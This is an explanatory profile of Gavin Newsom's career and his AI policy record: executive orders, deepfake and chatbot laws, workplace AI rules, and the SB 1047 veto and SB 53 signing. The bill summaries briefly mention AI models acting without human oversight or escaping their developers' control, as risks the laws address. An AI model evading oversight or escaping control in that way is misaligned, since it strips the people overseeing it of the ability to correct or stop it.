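# Gavin Newsom: his career from San Francisco mayor to California governor, and his part in AI law

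## What did Newsom do before he became governor?

Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, has been governor of California since January 2019 and leaves office in January 2027. Most of the leading American AI companies are based in the state, so his decisions on bills can determine the rules for much of the industry. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties and liability on developers of the largest AI models, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

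### Wine, restaurants and city politics

Newsom, a San Franciscan born in 1967, graduated from Santa Clara University in 1989 with a degree in political science. According to The Spectator, he first took a sales job with an uncle, and his father then arranged another for him with Walter Shorenstein, a real-estate magnate. In 1992 he opened a wine shop, PlumpJack, on Fillmore Street in San Francisco. Its investors included Gordon Getty, an heir to the Getty oil fortune and a close friend of Newsom's father. PlumpJack is a nickname for Shakespeare's Falstaff and the title of an opera by Getty.

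The group added a café in 1993, an inn at the Squaw Valley ski resort in 1994 and a Napa Valley winery in 1995, and later bars and clothing stores. It eventually employed more than 700 people, and by 2002 Newsom's business holdings were worth over $6.9 million.

The extent of Getty's role in these businesses became an issue in Newsom's campaigns. Newsom has said Getty's stake in the wine store was $7,500, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. The same article cites a 2003 San Francisco Chronicle finding that Getty was the chief investor in 10 of Newsom's 11 businesses, which Newsom's father angrily dismissed as "a delusion that the Gettys rain money on Gavin." Both figures can be right, because the $7,500 covers only the wine store and not other businesses such as the hotel. Getty said he backed the first venture because he treated Newsom like a son, and the later ones because the first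 had done well.

Newsom entered politics through Willie Brown. He volunteered for Brown's 1995 mayoral campaign and hosted a fundraiser at his café. Brown won, appointed him to the city's Parking and Traffic Commission in 1996, and in February 1997 named him to a vacant seat on the Board of Supervisors, San Francisco's legislature. Newsom won a full term in 1998 and was reelected in 2000 and 2002 in a district that included Pacific Heights and the Marina and had the highest incomes in the city.

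Newsom called himself a social liberal and a fiscal watchdog, and spent much of his early effort on the unreliable municipal railway. The health department had classed wine as food and made him install a $2,700 mop sink in his carpeted shop, and as a new supervisor he told a newspaper that he meant to work through this sort of bureaucracy. After progressives took most of the board in 2000, he was out of step with his colleagues. Richard DeLeon, a political scientist at San Francisco State University, told KQED, the local public broadcaster, that they saw Newsom as something of a pariah, a centrist whom Brown had hand-picked.

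### Care Not Cash

Newsom made his name with Care Not Cash, a 2002 ballot initiative to change San Francisco's welfare payments. The city paid monthly cash aid to poor single adults with no other support, including those who were homeless. *Proposition N* (2002), a voter guide from the local urban-policy group SPUR, described the complaint that the city paid far more than its neighbors, which many people believed drew homeless people from elsewhere and, for those with addictions, paid for drugs and alcohol. Newsom's initiative would replace most of the check with shelter or housing and support services, and spend the savings on more of both. Homeless advocates fought it hard. Nearly 60 percent of voters approved it in November 2002, but court challenges held it up until May 3, 2004, when Newsom was mayor.

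*Care Not Cash Is Achieving Its Goals* (2008), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, compared what recipients got before and after the program began. Before it, a single homeless adult received $332 or $410 a month, depending on the type of aid. Afterward, the typical payment was $59 or $65, plus an offer of shelter. Those who got a room became entitled to a full grant again, but most of it went to rent. Including the room and services, the auditors valued a housed client's benefits at about $1,300 a month.

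The number of homeless people on the rolls fell from 2,632 in December 2003 to 642 four years later, and the program housed 2,127 people in that time. But most of the drop came soon after the city cut the payments, when the program had only 684 rooms, so many of the people who left the rolls cannot have moved into them. The auditors thought the program had probably reduced the incentive for homeless people to gather in San Francisco, but said they could not show causation without further study.

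Critics and officials also counted housing differently. The auditors credited the program with adding 1,321 units for homeless people, but Jennifer Friedenbach of the Coalition on Homelessness, an advocacy group, told KQED that it had created no new housing. The program leased rooms in existing residential hotels and reserved them for its clients, and the auditors acknowledged that the rooms might already have been affordable housing. The coalition's study, described in POOR Magazine's *Outrageous Undercount of Homeless People in San Francisco*, found that some people had gained housing, while others on reduced aid reported more hunger, and homeless people outside the welfare system reported losing stable shelter places. Trent Rhorer, who ran the city's Human Services Agency, told KQED that the program "was about welfare reform" and that ending homelessness had never been the goal.

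As a candidate for governor, Newsom said he had cut San Francisco's street population by 40 percent. Nichols (2018), in *Fact-checking Gavin Newsom’s record ‘solving’ homelessness in San Francisco*, pointed out that this figure covered 2002 to 2009, from two years before he became mayor to two years before he left. From 2002 to 2011, the drop was 31 percent. The total homeless population, including people in shelters, rose slightly during his time in office, from 6,248 in January 2005 to 6,455 in January 2011. These numbers fit his claim poorly, but they do show a real shift from sidewalks to shelter during years that included a deep recession.

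### The 2003 election

Care Not Cash gave Newsom donors, volunteers and an issue for the 2003 mayoral race. On November 4 he led a field of nine with 41.9 percent, and Matt Gonzalez, a Green Party supervisor, came second with 19.6 percent. Much of the city's left then united behind Gonzalez for the runoff. The left derided Newsom as "Republican Lite," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brown’s Pick Favored in S.F. Mayoral Race*. Opponents also covered the Haight-Ashbury district with fliers reading "He Gettys It," according to the newspaper's post-election article *New Mayor Must Govern a City of Conflicting Ideals*. National Democrats, alarmed that they might lose San Francisco to the Greens, sent Bill Clinton and Al Gore to campaign for Newsom.

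On December 9 Newsom won by 133,546 votes to 119,329, or 52.8 percent to 47.2. The result was close even though his campaign had outspent his rival's nearly six to one, according to the San Francisco Bay Guardian's *Ethics equity* (2007). He took office on January 8, 2004, aged 36, and sold his share of the businesses inside the city but kept those outside it. Four years later no serious rival ran, and he won a second term with about 74 percent of the vote.

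### The marriage licenses of 2004

In his fifth week as mayor, Newsom moved to have San Francisco issue marriage licenses to same-sex couples, which made him known nationally. California law limited marriage to a man and a woman, and voters had reaffirmed that limit in 2000. Counties issue marriage licenses, and because San Francisco is both a city and a county, Newsom had an opening that most mayors lack.

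The California Supreme Court's *Lockyer v. San Francisco* (2004) describes the sequence of events. On February 10, Newsom wrote to the county clerk, asking her to work out how to change the forms so that the city could issue marriage licenses "without regard to gender or sexual orientation." He argued that the equal-protection clause of the state constitution, which he had sworn to uphold, required this. The clerk replaced "bride" and "groom" with "first applicant" and "second applicant," added a warning that other places might not recognize the marriages, and began issuing licenses on February 12. Opponents sued the next day, but the local court declined to stop the weddings immediately. The state attorney general, Bill Lockyer, then petitioned the California Supreme Court directly, and it ordered the city to stop on March 11. By then, about 4,000 couples had married.

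On August 12 the court ruled against the city. It held that a local official with a duty to carry out a statute may not refuse because he believes the statute unconstitutional, unless a court has already ruled that it is. As an example of the risk, the justices imagined a local official who opposed gun control and refused to enforce a ban on assault weapons. The court did not decide whether same-sex couples had a right to marry. The justices agreed unanimously that Newsom had exceeded his authority. They voted 5–2 to void the marriages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State’s High Court Voids S.F. Same-Sex Marriages*.

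The ruling left the constitutional question open, and the city and a group of couples took it to court. They won before a trial judge in 2005 and lost on appeal in October 2006. On May 15, 2008, the California Supreme Court ruled for them in *In re Marriage Cases* (2008). Weddings resumed that June and continued for less than five months, until voters passed Proposition 8 in November and wrote a ban into the state constitution. Its supporters had built a television advertisement around footage of Newsom declaring that same-sex marriage was coming "whether you like it or not," and some observers noticed the polls shift toward the measure after it aired. "No one regrets that more than him," an adviser, Mike Farrah, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Gavin Newsom’s life story is a study in contrasts* (2010).

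A federal judge struck down Proposition 8 in 2010, and same-sex weddings resumed in June 2013 after the US Supreme Court dismissed its sponsors' appeal. The Court extended the right to same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, and California's voters removed the unenforceable ban from their constitution in 2024. Newsom had lost the legal argument about his own powers, but the law eventually allowed the marriages he had supported. After the 2004 presidential election, prominent Democrats, including Senator Dianne Feinstein, blamed him for contributing to their party's defeat.

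### Health care, wireless and open data

His largest social program as mayor was Healthy San Francisco, which opened in 2007. Uninsured residents, who included about 82,000 adults at the time, could enroll for regular care at a network of public and nonprofit clinics. The program also required employers to spend a minimum amount on their workers' health care, an idea Supervisor Tom Ammiano had championed. Newsom's supporters called it universal health care, which slightly overstates it because the program is not insurance and does not cover treatment outside the city. The local restaurant association sued over the employer requirement. A federal appeals court upheld the requirement in 2008, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

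Newsom's best-known technology project, free wireless internet across San Francisco, was never built. His administration chose EarthLink to build the network and sell faster connections, and Google to pay for a slower free service. The deal needed the approval of the Board of Supervisors, where members objected to its terms. In 2007, while they were still bargaining, EarthLink decided that city networks were a bad business and pulled out.

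Newsom had more success with open data, perhaps because it didn't depend on anyone outside city hall. In August 2009 San Francisco launched DataSF, a website that published city records, such as crime reports, in a form programmers could use. That October, Newsom directed city departments to add to it. Outside developers built applications with the data at no cost to the city. The Board of Supervisors put the policy into an ordinance in 2010, and the site continued after he left the mayor's office.

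### Lieutenant governor

Newsom announced a run for governor in April 2009. Jerry Brown, who had been governor from 1975 to 1983, led him by more than 20 points in most polls, and Newsom withdrew that October. The following year he ran for lieutenant governor and beat the Republican incumbent, Abel Maldonado, by 50.2 percent to 39.0. He won re-election in 2014 with 57.2 percent.

The lieutenant governor takes over if the governor dies or resigns, acts as governor when the governor is out of the state, breaks ties in the state Senate, and sits on a few boards, including those of the public universities and the commission that manages state lands. The office has little power otherwise, and its holder doesn't sign bills or run a large agency. Newsom was openly bored in the job. In 2012 he started hosting a television talk show. That year he also called Sacramento, the state capital, "dull" and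 said he was there only once a week.

In February 2013, Newsom published *Citizenville*, in which he argued that government had fallen far behind the technology its citizens used every day. He proposed that agencies publish their data so that companies and volunteers could build services officials would never think of, much as phone makers let outsiders write apps. The title plays on FarmVille, an online game in which people tended imaginary farms, and Newsom suggested using such games' techniques to reward residents for improving their neighborhoods. The book is optimistic about technology companies and treats slow government as the main obstacle.

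Two projects followed from it. Newsom worked with a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, on the California Report Card, a mobile site where residents graded the state on six issues. In 2015 he and an institute at California Polytechnic State University launched Digital Democracy, which used face and voice recognition to make recordings of legislative hearings searchable. He also pressed for more computer science teaching, and in September 2016 Brown signed a bill Newsom had sponsored to start planning for such teaching from kindergarten up.

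A politician with no power over legislation can still go to the voters, and in November 2016 Newsom backed three ballot measures:

| Measure | What it proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 62 | Repeal of the death penalty | Failed |
| Proposition 63 | Background checks for buying ammunition and a ban on large-capacity magazines | Passed |
| Proposition 64 | Legal recreational cannabis for adults aged 21 or older | Passed |

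Proposition 63 was Newsom's own initiative. Proposition 64 drew on the work of a commission he convened with the American Civil Liberties Union of California in 2013.

By then he had been openly preparing to succeed Brown for well over a year. He finished first in the June 2018 primary with 33.7 percent of the vote, and in November he defeated the Republican businessman John Cox by 62 percent to 38 (7,721,410 votes to 4,742,825). He took office on January 7, 2019.

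### The powers he took over

A California governor's main power over legislation is the veto. After both houses of the Legislature pass a bill, the governor usually has 12 days to sign or veto it, and about a month for the hundreds that arrive as the year's session closes. If he does neither, the bill becomes law without his signature. He can also remove or reduce individual spending items in a budget while approving the rest. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. Democrats have held that many seats throughout Newsom's governorship, but the Legislature has not overridden a veto since Jerry Brown's first period in office, so in practice a vetoed proposal needs a new bill to become law.

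A governor can issue an executive order, a written instruction to state agencies, without a vote. The order can tell departments what to study, buy or report, but it cannot create a statute, and a later governor can withdraw it. Appointments give the governor more influence over the state's daily work. The governor chooses agency heads, judges and members of many boards, often subject to Senate confirmation, and fills vacancies in several elected offices. The attorney general, who enforces many of the state's laws against companies, is elected separately and does not answer to the governor.

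The governor can also call the Legislature into special session, outside its regular calendar, to deal with a subject he names. Legislators must meet, but they do not have to pass any laws, and any they do pass must concern that subject or closely related matters.

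## How has he governed since 2019, and how did AI become part of the job?

Early in his governorship, Newsom used his executive powers to halt executions. The moratorium he imposed on March 13, 2019, covered 737 people on death row, although voters had rejected a death penalty repeal he backed in 2016. In November 2026, he announced that he would commute all 548 remaining death sentences to life without parole. He wrote in his letter on the decision, published in YubaNet's *Governor Newsom releases letter to California on the death penalty* (2026), that the state could not apply the penalty fairly and had convicted innocent people. The commutations leave the death penalty in state law.

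On March 19, 2020, he issued the first statewide stay-at-home order of the COVID-19 pandemic. Anger at his closures of schools and businesses fed a campaign to recall him. The campaign grew after he attended a dinner party at the French Laundry, an expensive Napa Valley restaurant, while urging Californians to avoid gatherings. Voters rejected the recall in September 2021 by 61.9 percent to 38.1. In November 2022 he won a second term with 59.2 percent of the vote, defeating the Republican state senator Brian Dahle.

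In 2025, after Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional districts at President Trump's urging, Newsom led the campaign for Proposition 50, which replaced California's districts with ones meant to win Democrats up to five more seats. It passed that November with about 64 percent of the vote.

Politicians and reporters widely expect Newsom to run for president in 2028. He has said he won't run if former Vice President Kamala Harris does, and that he will decide by early January, according to KFBK News Radio's *Newsom To Decide On 2028 Presidential Bid By January* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Does Gavin Newsom have any regrets?*, described Newsom's exit interview at the Sacramento Press Club on November 23 as a preview of that campaign. Newsom praised California's record on AI, renewable energy and housing, and answered awkward questions by attacking Trump.

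Judgments of his eight years vary with the subject. In KQED's *A Look Back at Governor Newsom's Legacy in Sacramento*, political correspondent Marisa Lagos credited him with aggressive action on climate change and a larger state health program. She also thought he had taken on homelessness, which earlier governors had avoided, but that the numbers showed little progress. Hart (2026) was harsher in *Gov. Gavin Newsom took on homelessness. As he exits, California's crisis remains*, concluding that the crisis got worse even though his programs moved thousands of people indoors.

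In *Gavin Newsom's legacy*, the columnist Dan Walters (2026) blames Newsom for the state's financial problems. In 2022 Newsom announced a $97.5 billion surplus, and he and the Legislature increased spending. His administration later acknowledged that it had overestimated future revenue by $165 billion. California now spends more than it takes in even in ordinary years.

### Why AI reached his desk

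California's revenue is hard to forecast because it rises and falls with the stock market. The personal income tax supplies roughly two-thirds of the state's general fund. The top 1 percent of earners usually pay 40 to 50 percent of that tax, and many of them receive part of their pay in technology shares. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the Legislature on the budget, has estimated that stock pay at just four companies (Apple, Google, Meta and Nvidia) accounts for about a tenth of the income tax that employers withhold. At the Press Club, Newsom called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an "extraordinary talent" whose company had boosted state revenue, Miller reported.

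California had 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies, according to Newsom's first order on AI (State of California, *Executive order*). A rule that drove them away would cost the state money. He was careful at first, saying in *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* (Governor of California, 2023), "We're neither frozen by the fears nor hypnotized by the upside." *Newsom wants to shape AI’s future. Can California lead the way?* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) noted that he and legislators had been wary of regulating a technology they might not fully understand, and of hindering businesses that fuel the state's economy.

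### What he told state agencies to do

That first order, N-12-23, dates from September 6, 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. It mostly deals with how the state itself should buy and use generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Newsom put the Government Operations Agency in charge of much of the work. Readers can use the agency's list of milestones, *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order*, to compare the main deadlines with what followed.

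| Task | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Report on benefits and risks | 60 days after the order | Report in November 2023 |
| Guidelines for buying and using generative AI | January 2024 | Guidelines in March 2024 |
| Consider pilot projects | July 2024 | Contracts with vendors in May 2024 |
| Guidance on the effects on state workers | January 1, 2025 | Workforce report in July 2024 |

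The order also gave state security agencies until March 2024 to analyze how generative AI might threaten the energy grid, including in ways that could cause mass casualties, and then to give the governor a classified briefing. Their public recommendations had to address how systems could "remain under effective human control," a concern that later became central to his AI policy.

The pilot projects led to some practical use. In April 2025 the state announced agreements for its transportation department to use AI to study traffic jams and dangerous roads. The tax department would use a tool built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help call-center staff find answers in thousands of pages of reference material. These uses are modest, and the order only required agencies to "consider" pilots, not to adopt anything.

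Finding out what AI the state already used was harder. N-12-23 required each agency to name a senior manager and list its high-risk uses of generative AI, such as deciding who gets essential services. A separate 2023 law required a similar inventory for automated decision systems generally. Such inventories depend on each agency's own judgment of what counts as high risk. In 2025, nearly 200 state bodies responded to the second one, and none reported a high-risk system, although the prison system was using software to score people's risk of reoffending.

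On March 30, 2026, Newsom issued Executive Order N-5-26, which gave two departments 120 days, until late July, to recommend new certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. Companies would have to show how their systems reduce risks such as bias, civil rights violations and the spread of illegal content, StateScoop reported. The law firm Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) noted that the order does not tell agencies to reopen existing contracts. The order relies on the state's purchasing power, so a company that wants California's business may have to meet the standard wherever it is based. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) called the order "legally modest" but described it as part of a growing contest between California and the federal government over who regulates AI.

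One provision of N-5-26 targeted the federal government's power to label a supplier a supply-chain risk. The Defense Department had applied that label earlier that year to Anthropic, a San Francisco company. Under the order, the state's chief information security officer reviews such designations and issues guidance to state buyers, according to *California’s AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. California could then decide for itself whether to keep buying from a company that the federal government had shut out.

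On May 21, 2026, Newsom signed an order to prepare workers and businesses for disruption from AI. By then, that disruption was a much larger worry than the training of state employees, which N-12-23 had covered. A statute that September created new duties for private employers.

### Elections and deepfakes

Newsom's most ambitious attempt to control AI-made content failed in court. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a video that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her presidential campaign. Newsom said such manipulation should be illegal, and on September 17 he signed three bills on election deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, video or audio.

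AB 2839 let candidates, election officials and others sue people who knowingly spread materially deceptive election content, starting 120 days before an election. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label such content when users reported it. AB 2355 required political committees to disclose the use of AI in their advertisements.

Christopher Kohls, who had made the Harris video and called it parody, sued. On October 2, 2024, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel." The law allowed parody if it carried a label at least as large as any other text in the video. Mendez observed that in Kohls's case the label would fill the screen.

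In August 2025 the judge struck down both of the broader laws. He ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The First Amendment problem is harder for California to solve. Congress could amend Section 230, but a state law punishing false political speech would still have to respect the constitutional protection for satire and exaggeration, whatever tool produced them. The case did not cover the disclosure law for political committees.

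Newsom has had more room to regulate AI outside politics. In 2024 he also signed laws against sexual deepfakes and against using digital replicas of performers without consent, and the California AI Transparency Act, which requires large providers of generative AI to mark what their systems produce. He added to these laws on September 30, 2026. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks, updated civil and criminal laws on impersonation, and a rule that public comments at local government meetings must come from real people. These laws deal with fraud, consent and the origin of content, so officials don't have to judge whether a political message is deceptive.

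### Children and chatbots

On October 13, 2025, Newsom signed one bill on companion chatbots and vetoed another. Companion chatbots are AI systems designed to hold humanlike conversations and meet users' social needs. By then, parents had begun suing AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

The bill he signed, SB 243, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue.

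AB 1064, the bill he vetoed, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm, violence or eating disorders. Child-safety groups wanted this because companies would have had to rule out those harms before a child used the product. Technology companies objected that no one could guarantee that for a system that generates new text in every conversation.

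Newsom largely accepted the companies' point. In his veto message, he wrote that the restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He added that young people had to learn to use AI safely, and promised to work on another bill in 2026. His prediction was plausible, because "foreseeably capable" is a hard test for a general-purpose chatbot to meet. But supporters of AB 1064 could reply that children should not use a product that fails it.

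On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed 13 bills on children's use of social media and AI. One bars social media companies from giving users under 16 "addictive" features such as infinite scroll, and another makes companies liable if they fail to protect a child from harm, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026). He said parents "can't compete" with the engineering and the algorithms.

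That month he also signed a law requiring chatbot operators to assess their products' risks before releasing them, as ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported. SB 243 mostly governs conversations already under way. The new law adds a duty that applies before release, which is part of what supporters of AB 1064 had wanted. Newsom linked the stronger rules to Washington, telling reporters at the end of the month, "We have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership."

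### AI at work

Newsom had disappointed unions over automation before he faced a general bill on AI at work. In 2023 and again in 2024 he vetoed bills that would have required a human safety operator in heavy self-driving trucks. The Teamsters supported the bills to protect drivers' jobs and road safety, but Newsom considered the state's existing oversight of such vehicles sufficient.

In 2025 the California Federation of Labor Unions backed SB 7, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It covered automated decision systems, software that makes or helps make decisions about workers, such as those on hiring, pay, schedules or discipline. The bill would have required employers to notify workers in writing before using such a system and barred them from relying on it alone to discipline or fire anyone. Workers could have requested the data behind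 such a decision. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected to the bill's cost and to the number of routine tools it would cover.

Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025. He agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers, but criticized "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools." He also thought the limits on how employers could use the systems were too broad, and said the Legislature should first see how new rules from the state's privacy agency worked.

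A year later, on September 30, 2026, he signed four bills that the labor federation supported:

- SB 947, also by McNerney, bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire a worker.
- SB 951 requires employers to disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination.
- AB 1331 and AB 1883 restrict workplace surveillance. The governor's office highlighted a ban on surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms.

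The central rule of SB 947 had also been in SB 7, so in 2026 Newsom accepted something he had rejected as part of a larger bill. The protections his office listed do not include the general notice requirement he criticized in 2025. To that extent his position is consistent, because he had objected to burdening every employer that uses ordinary software, and the new law targets a specific misuse. His public explanation in 2026 was broader. He said AI "should expand opportunity" and should not "come at the expense of workers and families."

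Unions did not get the advance notice they had sought in SB 7, or the broader limits in an earlier version of AB 1331, which would have kept surveillance out of other places where workers take breaks or change clothes. SB 951 requires employers to disclose layoffs caused by AI but does not prevent them. An employer could also dispute whether AI was the cause, since companies often cut jobs for several reasons. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, welcomed the four laws as a beginning and said unions would keep pushing for more.

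He signed related rules that day preserving the right of doctors and other licensed providers to use their own judgment when AI assists with a patient's care, and barring lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. He also signed an order requiring state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence," because Trump had told American diplomats to say "super intelligence" instead.

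## Why did he veto one AI safety bill in 2024 and sign another in 2025?

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both SB 1047, which would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and SB 53, the disclosure law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

Both bills deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the bills identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The threshold is 10^26 operations, or basic calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A company can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply.

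### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, at market prices for cloud computing, according to the final text in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024). It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. Neither rule depended on the developer's revenue.

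The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms," which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety plan, and be able to shut the model down promptly. The plan had to describe tests for dangerous abilities and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The shutdown requirement, commonly called a kill switch, applied to training and to every copy the developer controlled. Developers that let anyone download their models did not have to be able to shut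 down copies controlled by others.

Before releasing a model, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general.

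The attorney general could seek damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. In its defense, a company could cite the quality of its safety plan and how the plan compared with those of similar developers, though neither would be conclusive.

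The Assembly passed the bill 49–15 on August 28, 2024, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), and the Senate approved the final text the next day. Elon Musk and AI safety groups supported it. Wiener told KQED that the danger was "not science fiction at all." He said people were already trying to do things like shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon, and that large models could make this easier.

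OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley fought the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). Representative Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco Democrat and former speaker of the House, said it would damage innovation and the American AI industry. Eight other members of Congress from California also intervened against it, an unusual step on a state bill.

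### The veto message

Newsom agreed that AI needed safety rules, but he objected to the bill's choice of which models and uses to regulate. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, that companies must adopt safety protocols, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

Newsom argued that the computation and cost of training were the wrong basis for regulation. SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, so he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He wrote that the bill would also apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted the law to consider whether AI was being used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive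 data. He also wanted any framework to be based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and to keep up with them.

Newsom's warning about smaller models was reasonable. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could have changed the bill's computation threshold every year, but not the $100 million minimum cost, so the law usually wouldn't have covered a cheap but dangerous model. Still, this was an odd reason to veto the whole bill. Newsom could have asked the Legislature to add rules for small models, whereas the veto left large ones without the bill's safeguards too.

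His argument about basic functions has a different problem. The duties fell on the company that trained the model, not on a shop that used it to answer customers' questions. And whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon depends mostly on its capabilities, not on its developer's purpose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if companies could build such systems unsafely, later restrictions on their use would be unenforceable.

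Wiener called the veto a setback. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had backed the bill, agreed in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), but said they would keep working on legislation.

### Lobbying and ambition

Newsom may instead have given in to the industry. The bill's opponents in Silicon Valley got the result they wanted, and he had a reason to listen to them because the state budget depends on technology fortunes. But he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month, and he had been cautious about AI rules since 2023.

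He also signed SB 53 a year later while some industry groups still opposed it. But legislators had weakened the bill after industry lobbying (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*), so his signature is only limited evidence that he resisted industry pressure. Lobbying probably affected what Newsom was willing to sign. It is harder to tell whether lobbying changed his mind about SB 1047, since he already shared much of the industry's view.

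Presidential ambition is a weaker explanation for the veto. Newsom had a national audience to consider, and Pelosi, one of his party's most powerful figures, disliked the bill. But ambition could also have led him to sign it, since he could then have campaigned on a pioneering safety law. In 2026, when he was much closer to deciding whether to run, he asked for stricter rules.

### The expert report

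In September 2024 Newsom asked three people to advise the state on AI policy: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college. Their group released a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025 and the final version on June 17.

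The group took no position on any bill. It recommended an approach it called "trust but verify," in which companies use their own expertise to manage risks but disclose enough for others to check their claims. Among its main recommendations were:

- public information about safety practices and testing before release
- legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who evaluate models
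- independent checks on companies' safety claims
- a system for reporting harm after release

Newsom had insisted on "empirical evidence and science." Bommasani and colleagues interpreted evidence broadly, arguing that policymakers should also use simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. A state that followed this advice could regulate before harm occurred.

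The California Report on Frontier AI Policy called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools." It said lawmakers should choose a measure that suits the rule's purpose, such as computation or a model's number of users. As the technology changes, the state should be ready to replace the measure, not just adjust the number. This supported Newsom's demand for adaptable rules, but it did not rule out the kind of threshold he had rejected.

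### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as "a pared-down successor" to SB 1047. According to a legislative analysis, *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025), Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, opposed it. The Senate gave it final approval by 29–8 on September 13, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

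SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold and drops the cost test. It also creates a category of large frontier developers, companies that together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Since the law still depends on the size of the model, and also on the size of the company, Newsom's objection to size thresholds cannot explain why he signed this bill and vetoed the earlier one, and SB 53's lighter duties are a better explanation.

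SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns "catastrophic risk," defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

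A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company must explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. The company chooses the standards, but the state can penalize it for breaking them. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

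Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework. They publish a shorter report when they release a model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Frontier developers of any size must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

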